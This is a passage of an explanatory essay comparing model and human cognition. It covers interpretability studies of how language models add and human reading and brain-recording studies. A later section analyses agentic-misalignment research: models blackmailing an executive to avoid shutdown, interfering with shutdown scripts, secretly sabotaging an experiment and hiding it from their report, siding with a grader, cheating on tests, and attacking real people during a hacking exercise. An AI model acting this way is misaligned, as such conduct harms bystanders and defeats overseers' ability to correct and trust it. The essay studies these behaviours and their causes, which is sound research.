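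The resulting diagram describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers changed Haiku's own internal states. In companion experiments, they suppressed the features for the final 6, and the answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit became 8, as in 9 plus 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2. It gave 91, so the account is incomplete.

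The addition-table feature also works outside arithmetic problems. Haiku used it to predict the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the team replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as the hypothesis implied.

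Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published the successes. The evidence for the two paths is good because the interventions changed particular digits, but it doesn't rule out other paths that the method missed.

### A mistaken report

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. They traced the sum again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to carrying.

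Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each ability. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned its method of adding because training rewarded correct predictions. Nothing required the explanation to describe the method. Haiku's answer therefore matches what a person might say about adding, but it is poor evidence of how Haiku adds.

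People also misdescribe their methods. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and Unconscious Strategy Discoveries*, gave eight-year-olds problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. Most of the children found the shortcut of ignoring the 5s before they could report it. They began answering too quickly to have done the arithmetic, but still said they had added and subtracted.

The two kinds of mistake may have different causes. The children later began to report the shortcut, which suggests that using it could eventually influence how they explained their answers. The Haiku study didn't test whether the model's explanations could change in this way.

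When a model writes out its working before answering, the written steps become part of its input. A model that writes "carry the 1" and then uses that 1 is therefore carrying, even if it finds 6 plus 9 by some other means internally.

### Rival accounts of model arithmetic

Two teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, both small open models, and gave apparently opposite descriptions of how they do arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, say that models use a "bag of heuristics" instead of a robust algorithm. In Llama 3 8B, for example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the probability of every answer in that range, and neurons with other rules raise the probability of 158 further. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic.

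Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe an algorithm they call the Clock. The models represent a number by its position on a straight line and on several circles, which are like clock faces with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks. On the ten-mark clock, starting at 6 and moving 9 marks leads to 5, the last digit of 15. The team replaced GPT-J's internal representation of a number with an idealised version built from these shapes, and this version preserved most of the information the model used to add. They could not isolate the step that turns the positions of two numbers into their sum.

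The two descriptions can fit the same neuron. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows a rule of thumb and also detects a position on the ten-mark clock. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether to call a collection of such neurons an algorithm.

Researchers also disagree about which layers perform the addition. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) attributes modular addition mainly to attention layers, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLP layers did most of the combining of the two numbers in GPT-J.

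In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) instead divide the work by column. They ran Llama 3 8B on 347 + 231, which is 578, but replaced the activity of the neurons for the units column with their activity during 261 + 512, which is 773. The answer became 573. Such swaps changed only the intended digit in 51% of trials for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The main experiments used sums without carries, where the columns don't affect one another. The groups of neurons were far larger than Nikankin's, covering about 60% of each layer on average, because the team selected neurons for their sensitivity to a digit rather than their effect on the answer.

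The teams also disagree about carrying. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used linear probes to detect carries in the internal states of Llama 3 8B Instruct, with nearly perfect accuracy by layer 19. But by about the same layer, a probe could also recover the whole sum. The carry follows from the sum and the original numbers, so the model may represent the carry without using it as a step. *MIB* (2025) describes a similar problem. An apparent carry signal was probably the tens digit of the answer, because the two always changed together in the test problems.

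Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that Qwen3-4B estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and rounds it down. If $r_j$ is the total of the column $j$ places to the right, the quantity is

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column totals 14 and the units column 11. For the hundreds digit, $\Phi$ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it must compute this carry before it writes the digits to the right. A small error in $\Phi$ changes the carry only when $\Phi$ is close to a whole number, and the model's mistakes clustered there.

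This theory implies a process signature that could distinguish the model from a person who carries. Adding 5,098 and 2,901 involves no carries, so it should be easy for the person. But for the thousands digit $\Phi$ is 0.999, so even a slight overestimate would make the model write 8 instead of 7. Adding 5,555 and 2,777 involves three carries, but $\Phi$ is 1.332, which leaves the model more room for error. If both kinds of sum were hard enough to produce errors, the person should find the second kind harder and the model the first.

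Neural networks can learn to carry. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) built a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, whose addition algorithm they could verify completely. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found an explicit carry in a small model trained on multiplication, and suggests that large models' training data never required them to learn one. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) reports that Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, did not learn a general rule for addition.

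### The many ways people add

A person adding 36 and 59 might carry, or add 36 and 60 and take away 1. Even for single digits, adults don't always use the same method. In *Selection of Procedures in Mental Addition* (1996), LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz found that adults reported remembering the answer on about seven in ten problems, and counting or breaking the sum into easier parts on the rest. These figures are approximate because they rely on people's reports of their own methods.

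Response times provide evidence that doesn't depend on such reports. Krueger and Hallford (1984), in *Why 2 + 2 = 5 looks so wrong*, found that people reject a false sum faster when it is odd and the correct sum is even, or the reverse. People therefore seem to check whether a sum is odd or even without working it out in full. The two-mark clock in language models also represents whether a sum is odd or even, though a model uses it to produce an answer and the people in this experiment were checking one.

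### The level-of-detail problem

Whether Haiku adds as people do depends on which people one compares it with and how finely one describes the steps.

| Description of the process | Person who carries | Person who adds 60 and takes away 1 | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 95 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses memorised one-digit sums | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses an approximate number | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carries a 1 | Yes | No | Not found |
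| Works on size and last digit at the same time | No | No | Yes |

Haiku adds more like the person who rounds than the one who carries, and the two people differ in two rows of the table. A claim that a model adds "like a human" therefore has to specify which human method.

The problem can be stated precisely. Let $T_M(x)$ be everything that happens inside the model while it solves problem $x$, and $T_P(x)$ everything that happens inside the person. A description $d$ records some of these events and leaves out the rest. The processes match at that level of detail if

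$$d\big(T_M(x)\big) = d\big(T_P(x)\big) \quad \text{for every problem } x \text{ in a given set}$$

Any two systems that add correctly match if $d$ records only the answer, while nothing matches if $d$ records every physical event, not even the same person on two different days. One can't say whether the processes match without choosing a $d$ between these extremes. Processes that match at a detailed level also match at any coarser level that only leaves things out, but processes that match at the coarser level may still differ in detail.

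Researchers should choose $d$ before comparing the systems, because otherwise they can adjust it until the processes match. The same problem affects attempts to identify an algorithm inside a network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers can make almost any network appear to implement almost any algorithm if there is no limit on how they translate the network's states into the algorithm's steps.

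The right level of comparison depends on what one wants to predict. Suppose a person and a model both use a memorised sum for 6 plus 9. If that sum were wrong, both should get the last digit wrong in 36 + 59 and in 26 + 49. But using the same memorised sum doesn't imply that both will have trouble with long chains of carries, because one or both might add without carrying.

### Reading times

For most tasks, nobody has a step-by-step account of how either a model or a person does them. Researchers instead look for statistical relationships between measurements of models and measurements of people.

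The longest-running comparison of this kind uses surprisal, the measure of a word's improbability from the dispute over grammar. People spend longer on words they find hard to predict. Researchers record how long people look at each word and fit a formula such as

$$\text{reading time} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{surprisal} + \beta_2 \times \text{length} + \beta_3 \times \text{rarity} + \text{error}$$

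They then measure how much worse the fit becomes without the surprisal term. Surprisal reliably improves the fit, but larger models often improve it less. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?*, Oh and Schuler (2023) found that larger models particularly underestimated how long people spend on names. A large model is trained on so much text that it can predict names most readers can't, so its surprisal for those names is too low.

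The main objection is that surprisal describes a model's output. Even a perfect fit would show only that the words people find unexpected are the ones the model gives low probability. The fit also fails on some difficult sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", where "raced" turns out to mean "that was raced". Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) found that about 2,000 people reading several kinds of confusing sentence slowed down much more than surprisal predicted. This suggests that people do something, perhaps reinterpreting the earlier words, that a word's probability doesn't capture.

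### Layers, reasoning length and response times

A technique called the logit lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. Yan applied it to Llama's arithmetic and found that the correct sum first became the top prediction between layers 23 and 31 of 32. Researchers can compare how the model's predictions change across layers with how long people take to add.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, calculated surprisal at every layer. Surprisal values from intermediate layers of large models fitted human reading data at least as well as those from small models. Values from earlier layers more closely matched quick measures, such as how long the eyes first rest on a word, while those from later layers more closely matched slower ones, such as the N400, an electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds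 after a word appears.

The poor fit of large models is therefore not a property of the whole network. But testing dozens of layers gives dozens of chances to find a good fit. Intermediate layers also predict less accurately than the final one, so they may resemble people for the same reason that small models do, because they can't yet predict the rare names.

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) looked for signs of competition between answers in *Signatures of Human-Like Processing in Transformer Forward Passes*. A person who is asked for the capital of Illinois may think of Chicago before settling on Springfield. In 20 models, the early layers also tended to favour the tempting wrong answer where people would be expected to hesitate. Adding measures of how predictions changed across layers improved forecasts of human behaviour, including response times, over those based on the models' final probabilities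 alone. This is closer to evidence about process, since the comparison includes intermediate stages. The objection is that layers are not units of time, because a model uses the same number for an easy word as for a hard one. The researchers therefore have to decide which change across layers corresponds to a person's delay.

Reasoning models don't have this limitation, because they can write more before answering a harder question. *The Cost of Thinking Is Similar Between Large Reasoning Models and Humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared the length of a model's written reasoning with people's solution times on seven kinds of task. Models wrote longer reasoning for problems that took people longer, and they tended to write the most for the kinds of task that were slowest for people.

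However, almost any method takes more work to solve harder problems. Quicksort and Mergesort work differently, but both take longer on longer lists, so their running times correlate strongly. A more informative test would compare problems whose order of difficulty depends on the method, like the four-digit sums above.

### Brain recordings

In brain studies, participants usually read or hear sentences while a scanner records their brain activity. Researchers give the same sentences to a language model and record the numbers in its internal state. For each small region of the brain, they fit a weighted sum of these numbers to the recorded activity, then test it on other sentences. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Architecture of Language*, found that the best models predicted nearly all of the variation that could be predicted given the noise in the recordings.

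A language model can predict brain activity well without sharing any steps with the brain. Suppose a brain region responds only to sentence length. The model's state also contains information about length, so the fitting procedure will find a weighted sum that tracks it, and the model will predict the region's activity well even if it has nothing else in common with the brain.

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed data from the earlier research and found problems of this kind. Some studies had divided sentences at random between fitting and testing, so recordings made moments apart could end up in both sets. Because brain activity changes slowly, a predictor that encoded only closeness in time did better than the language models. Untrained models had also scored surprisingly well on one set of recordings, but they predicted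 nothing beyond what sentence length and position could explain.

Some real predictive success remains under stricter tests, but it is also limited as evidence about mechanism. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), reviewing the field in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, treat a good fit as evidence that models capture information relevant to how people process language. They say that stronger claims about mechanism need further evidence, including evidence about timing and causes. Even the N400 may reflect either how predictable a word is or how hard its meaning is to fit into the sentence, and a model's success in predicting it does not show which explanation is right. The same caution applies to Centaur, whose best brain predictions may have come from anticipating which key a person would press.

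### What an intervention adds

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. The model also represents the months in a circle, with December next to January, and this pattern could wrongly suggest that it finds the answer by moving halfway round the circle.

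Researchers copied part of the model's internal state from a problem about months and inserted it while the model solved an ordinary addition problem. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the expected sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, and never a month. The months formed a circle in the model's internal state where it read the word "August", but not at the point in layer 18 where it combined the two numbers.

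The team also identified 28 neurons in that layer that do much of the adding. Disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the layer's other neurons of the same kind reduced it only to 86%. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the same research by Goodfire, where much of the team works, reports that the researchers had to enlarge the relevant signals to many times their natural size to steer the model towards a chosen month, so the explanation is still incomplete.

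A comparison of the circle with people's judgments of which months are close together would probably have found a high correlation. That would have shown that people and the model both represent the order of the months, but it would have been misleading about how the model calculates with them. An internal state can correlate with the answer even if it is a by-product that the model doesn't use to produce the answer. In an intervention, researchers change the state and check whether the answer changes as the proposed process predicts.

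Intervening on a model can show how the model adds, but not whether people add the same way. The nearest equivalents in people, such as brain damage, are less precise. Dehaene and Cohen (1991) described a man with brain damage who could tell that 2 + 2 = 9 was wrong but not that 2 + 2 = 5 was. He had largely lost exact arithmetic but could still estimate, much as Haiku kept the approximate size of a sum when researchers suppressed its path for the last digit. This resemblance supports the idea that people and Haiku both have separate exact and approximate processes. It doesn't extend to what the exact process does, since Haiku's path finds only the last digit and people can remember a whole sum.

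Experimenters can also disrupt healthy people's arithmetic by giving them a second task. Fürst and Hitch (2000) asked people to add three-digit numbers while doing another task that demanded their attention. The second task hurt their performance more when the sums involved more carries, so they were presumably carrying. If Haiku has no separate carrying step, researchers could not reproduce this effect by disrupting one, however closely its answers matched theirs.

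## Whether models that blackmail to avoid shutdown act from a human motive

A motive is harder to look for inside a model than a step in arithmetic, such as carrying a 1. A motive is a goal-like state that combines with beliefs to cause actions across many different situations, and people usually infer it from behavior. In 2025, several language models threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he stopped their shutdown, and the human motive for such a threat seems obvious.

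### An email assistant called Alex

The threats came from Anthropic's experiments on *agentic misalignment*, in which models working on their own took harmful actions nobody asked for. In the scenario, described in Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers deliberately removed less harmful ways to respond, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026).

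The Decoder reported the highest blackmail rates:

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

An article in Lawfare compares the models' conduct to crimes committed with a guilty mind. It quotes GPT-4.5's reasoning in one run, which began, "Given the explicit imminent threat of termination to my existence". The article argues that the best way to understand what the models did is to look at the threat of replacement and the incentive this gives a system with goals, but it doesn't claim that models have real intentions.

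The experiments tested only models, so nobody knows how often people would resort to blackmail in the same situation. Most employees about to lose their jobs probably would not, though more might if they expected to be killed. Without human results, the experiments cannot show an output match. The blackmail seems human because readers can easily imagine a reason for it.

### Four explanations for one threat

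The obvious explanation for the blackmail is that the model has a drive for self-preservation like a person's and treats its continued existence as an end in itself.

The model may instead be continuing a story. Developers train it to write the part of an assistant, much as a novelist writes a character, and it fills in whatever they didn't specify from its training text. An AI that discovers a secret just before its shutdown is a familiar character in science fiction, and it often resists.

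The model might also be pursuing a goal that the prompt gave it. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the model keeps running, so it could resist shutdown as a means to that goal without caring about survival itself.

Finally, training may have rewarded similar behaviour. A model rewarded for finishing tasks despite obstacles might treat the executive as one more obstacle. In a more sophisticated version of this account, the model has learned to represent its *grader*, the process that scores its answers, and does whatever it predicts the grader will reward.

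These explanations predict the same email but differ about what should happen when researchers change the situation.

| Change | Survival drive | Character in a story | Assigned goal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The replacement will pursue the same goal equally well | Blackmail continues | Continues if the story still invites it | Stops | Depends on past rewards |
| Nobody threatens the model, but the company abandons its goal | Stops | Continues if the story still invites it | Continues | Depends on past rewards |
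| The model trains on stories about AIs that behave well | Little change | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| The model comes to believe that graders reward something else | Little change | Little change | Little change | Changes, if the model tracks its grader |

The explanations can also be true at the same time. For instance, a model might write the part of a character who fears death. The character would then have a survival drive even if nothing else in the model did.

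### Separating the threat from the goal

The 2025 experiments included some of these changes. According to The Jerusalem Post, misconduct was most likely when a model faced replacement or a direct conflict between goals. The Decoder reports that many models still resorted to blackmail when there was no goal conflict and the company was replacing them only to improve performance.

That result counts against the simplest version of the assigned-goal explanation, but the reasons the models gave are compatible with other versions. They often wrote that they distrusted the replacement or doubted management's honesty, and some wrote that keeping them running was in the company's best interest. A model that expects its successor to do the job badly has a reason to resist replacement even if its only goal is to get the job done. A cleaner test would give the model convincing evidence that its successor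 would do the job better, since a model with only that goal should then accept replacement.

The prompt may also have encouraged self-preservation. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, a collection of reactions to the study, quotes Wyatt Walls on a test suggesting that the behaviour depended on one line of the instructions, about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. If removing that line makes the behaviour disappear, the prompt supplied much of the motive. The article replies that people will routinely give models instructions like this. That is a good reason to worry about blackmail, but it doesn't make a survival drive more likely.

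A test in which models could interfere with their own shutdown has the same ambiguity. Models were given a series of maths problems and warned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that Grok 4 interfered with the shutdown about 90% of the time. But the shutdown would have stopped the model from finishing the problems, so either a survival drive or the goal of completing the assigned task could explain the interference. Letting the model avoid shutdown by leaving the problems unfinished would distinguish the two explanations.

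The Jerusalem Post reports that models also behaved more dangerously when they concluded that the situation was real than when they concluded it was a test. This seems to contradict the idea that they were knowingly acting out a fiction, since a model that believes no one can be harmed has less reason to hold back. It is weaker evidence against the character explanation as a whole, because a character in a thriller doesn't know it is in one, and a model writing that character's thoughts would write that the danger is real. The finding also fits the reward explanation, because a model that suspects a test may behave as it expects the testers to prefer. To know whether the belief caused the difference, the researchers would need to assign it themselves, since the runs in which models concluded the situation was real may have differed from the others in other ways.

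### Changing the stories a model has read

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had blackmailed people. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, after also considering whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. The safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using tools to carry out a job. They suggest that, in an unfamiliar job, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from earlier training text about how an AI would behave.

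One experiment changed only the AI's name in a scenario that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. A general survival drive would not explain why the name matters, but the difference makes sense if the model is writing a character, because the name helps determine which character it writes. The rate was still high under the name Claude, so safety training had not made even that character behave reliably.

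The researchers then trained a base model on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of fiction in which AIs behave well, followed by ordinary chat training. It misbehaved significantly less than a model that had only the chat training, even though the stories did not specifically concern blackmail or resemble the test scenarios. In a larger experiment, adding positive stories and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

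This is a counterfactual test of the character explanation, and the prediction held. The result doesn't rule out a survival drive, because stories could teach a model to restrain one. Anthropic's other training results have the same limitation. Across three tests covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

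A much smaller set of conversations, in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, worked just as well. The model learned nothing directly about its own shutdown, yet it almost entirely stopped blackmailing. Similarly, a person who learns to think carefully about other people's moral problems may behave better when threatened, while fearing death as much as before. We can't tell from a falling rate of misconduct whether training removed a motive or added a stronger one against acting on it.

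To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could measure resistance to shutdown that breaks no rules, as *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) does. The researchers trained models on answers that defend their continued operation. One answer to "Are you alive?" said that the model was not biologically alive, but that replacing it would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. They then tested the models in 36 interactive scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. Self-preserving behaviour was strongest after training on answers that a model had rewritten to include such reasons. In one conversation, which a separate model scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the trained model argued clearly for staying in operation without refusing instructions or deceiving anybody.

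Training on short written answers can therefore give a model a tendency to defend its existence. This tendency doesn't depend on the evolutionary history behind human self-preservation, but that alone doesn't make it superficial. It carried over from single answers to conversations of up to eight turns, as we would expect of a motive. A more demanding test of whether it is a motive would be to see if it also affects choices that never mention shutdown.

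### A score of zero and a new kind of sabotage

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the original misalignment test, according to The Next Web (2026). The article also argues that playing an evil AI is no excuse, since the model's actions do the same harm. The harm is the same, but if a model's conduct depends on its role, anyone predicting that conduct needs to know which situations will bring the role out.

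A score of zero is weak evidence about the role or the motive behind the original behaviour. Anthropic had trained two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for new kinds of misconduct in models from six developers. In one scenario, a model works as a research agent at an AI company. Its team plans to remove another model's internal representations of introspection. The agent reads old messages in which it objected that this would take away the other model's ability to withdraw consent. The project leader has restricted the agent's right to post, and the experiment will run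 that night.

In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team. Instead, it zeroed out the data that specified what to remove, so the experiment would appear to succeed but have no effect. It left the change out of its summary for the team and admitted it only when the project leader asked direct questions before the release.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference once, and the other ten models never did. Open interference was more common among these eleven models, ranging from 2 to 13 runs out of 20. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because they developed the scenario by searching for failures in a few of the models.

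In the run with the zeros, Gemini wrote out a plan to avoid detection, so the sabotage was not an ordinary mistake. But the plan doesn't show whether the objection was the model's own. The old messages had already given the character an opinion, a grievance and a history of protest, and Gemini's actions were consistent with that story. Researchers could rerun the scenario without those messages, or with messages showing that the agent had supported the experiment. If Gemini still sabotaged it, the objection would be more likely to come from a tendency that Gemini has across many situations.

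In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test. It concealed its interference in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%), a difference too small to show whether suspicion had any effect. Such conduct has also occurred in a real situation. Lynch and colleagues describe an AI agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib to make him reverse his decision to reject its code.

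### Whether the model sides with its grader

The reward explanation is hard to test by observation alone. If a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that cares about the grader's verdict behaves exactly like one that cares about the developers' wishes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these two motives by changing what models believed.

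The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents with opposite content. In one set, the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. They put these claims in training documents instead of the prompt because a model might disbelieve a strange claim in a prompt or recognise it as a test.

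Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that rewarded capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, believing grader rewards completion | Broke promise, believing grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
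| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A fixed commitment to honesty would have produced similar rates in both columns, and following the leadership would have produced more broken promises in the second column than in the first. The late version instead followed the grader, and often wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so. Before it read any of the documents, it broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, much as if it believed that graders reward finishing the task.

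The same pattern appeared with beliefs unrelated to ethics, such as whether the grader or the users preferred a certain style of code. Across 14 coding tests, the models on average sided with the grader more as training continued. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less. This makes it unlikely that the later versions were simply following whatever the documents said.

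Siding with the grader is closer to a motive than a habit is, because the model's actions change with its beliefs as they would if it had that goal. But the goal is odd by human standards. People usually want approval from somebody in particular, and they don't normally ignore their employer to please an automatic scoring program. Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure cannot show why the model seeks approval. A model might pursue the grader's approval as an end in itself or to avoid modification. In the second case, the underlying motive would be something like self-preservation.

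These results concern promises and code, so they don't show that reward caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues found evidence against that explanation for Claude, since their models' behaviour on the misalignment tests improved during reinforcement learning (training by reward). The two findings are compatible because OpenAI's run rewarded only capabilities, while Anthropic's training also included tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. A model that learns to please its grader will behave well if the grader rewards good behaviour. A version of the contrastive test that measured blackmail would show whether Claude had learned to behave better or had learned only that graders prefer good behaviour.

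### Turning up desperation

Another approach is to change a possible motive inside the model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for representations of 171 emotions. The model wrote short stories about characters feeling each emotion, and the researchers recorded its internal states while it read them. For each emotion they calculated a vector, a list of numbers that marks a direction in the model's internal states:

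$$v_{\text{desperate}} = \bar{h}_{\text{desperate stories}} - \bar{h}_{\text{stories about all emotions}}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average internal state. The researchers also removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral text. They could then measure how strongly a state points in the "desperate" direction, or *steer* the model by adding some of the vector to its state while it runs.

The vectors do more than detect emotional words. When a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, the "afraid" vector became more active as the stated dose rose to a dangerous level, though nothing else in the message changed. Steering with the vectors also changed which activities the model said it preferred. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's Elo rating by an average of 212 points. If Elo ratings work here as they do in chess, the model would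 choose that activity about 77% of the time over one it had previously liked equally.

In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and chose to threaten the executive. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. According to Anthropic, adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Subtracting the "calm" vector led to extreme replies, including one in which the model wrote in capital letters that it chose blackmail over death.

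Other emotions had effects that would make sense in a person. Reducing "nervous" increased blackmail, as though the model hesitated less. A moderate amount of "anger" also increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

These interventions are the best evidence so far that an emotional concept helps cause the blackmail. They support a mechanism match only at a coarse level, where people and the model both have an internal state connected with desperation that makes extreme actions more likely.

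One question is whose desperation the state represents. The same vector also became active when the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair quiet, and it switched to Alex's situation when the model began to write as Alex. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, the vectors represent whichever emotion matters for the text at that point. The researchers found no persistent neural activity corresponding to a lasting mood in the assistant, although the model can recover earlier emotions from the earlier text. This is what one would expect from a system that writes characters, and it resembles a novelist's understanding of a character's fear at least as much as being afraid.

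The other reason is that desperation is not a goal. In a separate experiment, where the model had to write code that met impossible requirements, adding "desperate" made it cheat on the tests more often, sometimes while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical. That task involved no threat of shutdown. The state therefore affects behaviour in different situations, as a motive must, but it seems to push the model towards whatever it is already trying to do. The model was trying to avoid replacement in one experiment and to pass tests in the other, and either aim could have come from the prompt, the character or past rewards. To find a survival drive, researchers would need to identify a representation of the model's own continued operation and show that changing it alters the model's choices in many settings.

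Anthropic concludes that it can help to reason about models in the vocabulary of human psychology, even if they feel nothing. The steering results support this for "desperate" and "calm", because someone who knew only about people could have guessed their effects. But the results don't show that a model that acted desperately wanted to live.

### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

If a person sincerely says an action would hurt somebody and then does it anyway, we usually assume another motive was stronger. A model behaved similarly in a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

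In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

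During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have attacked because it believed they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the episode without internet access. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

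With about four such additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

An explicit prohibition therefore had a large effect, whereas facts about who would suffer had no detectable effect. This is evidence against the idea that concern for the maintainer guided the model's actions, because learning that he was real should then have reduced the attacks. There is also evidence against a simple mistake about whether he was real, since the model could draw the right conclusion from the same summary when asked.

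Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, showed this gap. They often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that researchers were testing its alignment. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

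People have gaps like this too. Someone can believe that reading a partner's messages is wrong and do it anyway, because jealousy is stronger than the belief, because they have talked themselves into an excuse, or because they didn't stop to think. The human case is a conflict of motives because the belief is present when the person acts and gives them a reason not to. The experiment doesn't show that this happens in the models. They answered the question in one run and attacked in another, so the judgment in their answer may have played no part in the run with the attack. Depending on the model, 43% to 89% of the runs with an attack contained no explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

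Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Kutasov and colleagues explained the Claude 4 models' behavior similarly, since their safety training had consisted mostly of chat. On this account, the model's answer to a direct question and its attack during a task come from separately trained habits, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to add in one way and to describe addition in another. Temptation would not have to overcome a scruple, because the scruple would have no effect during the task.

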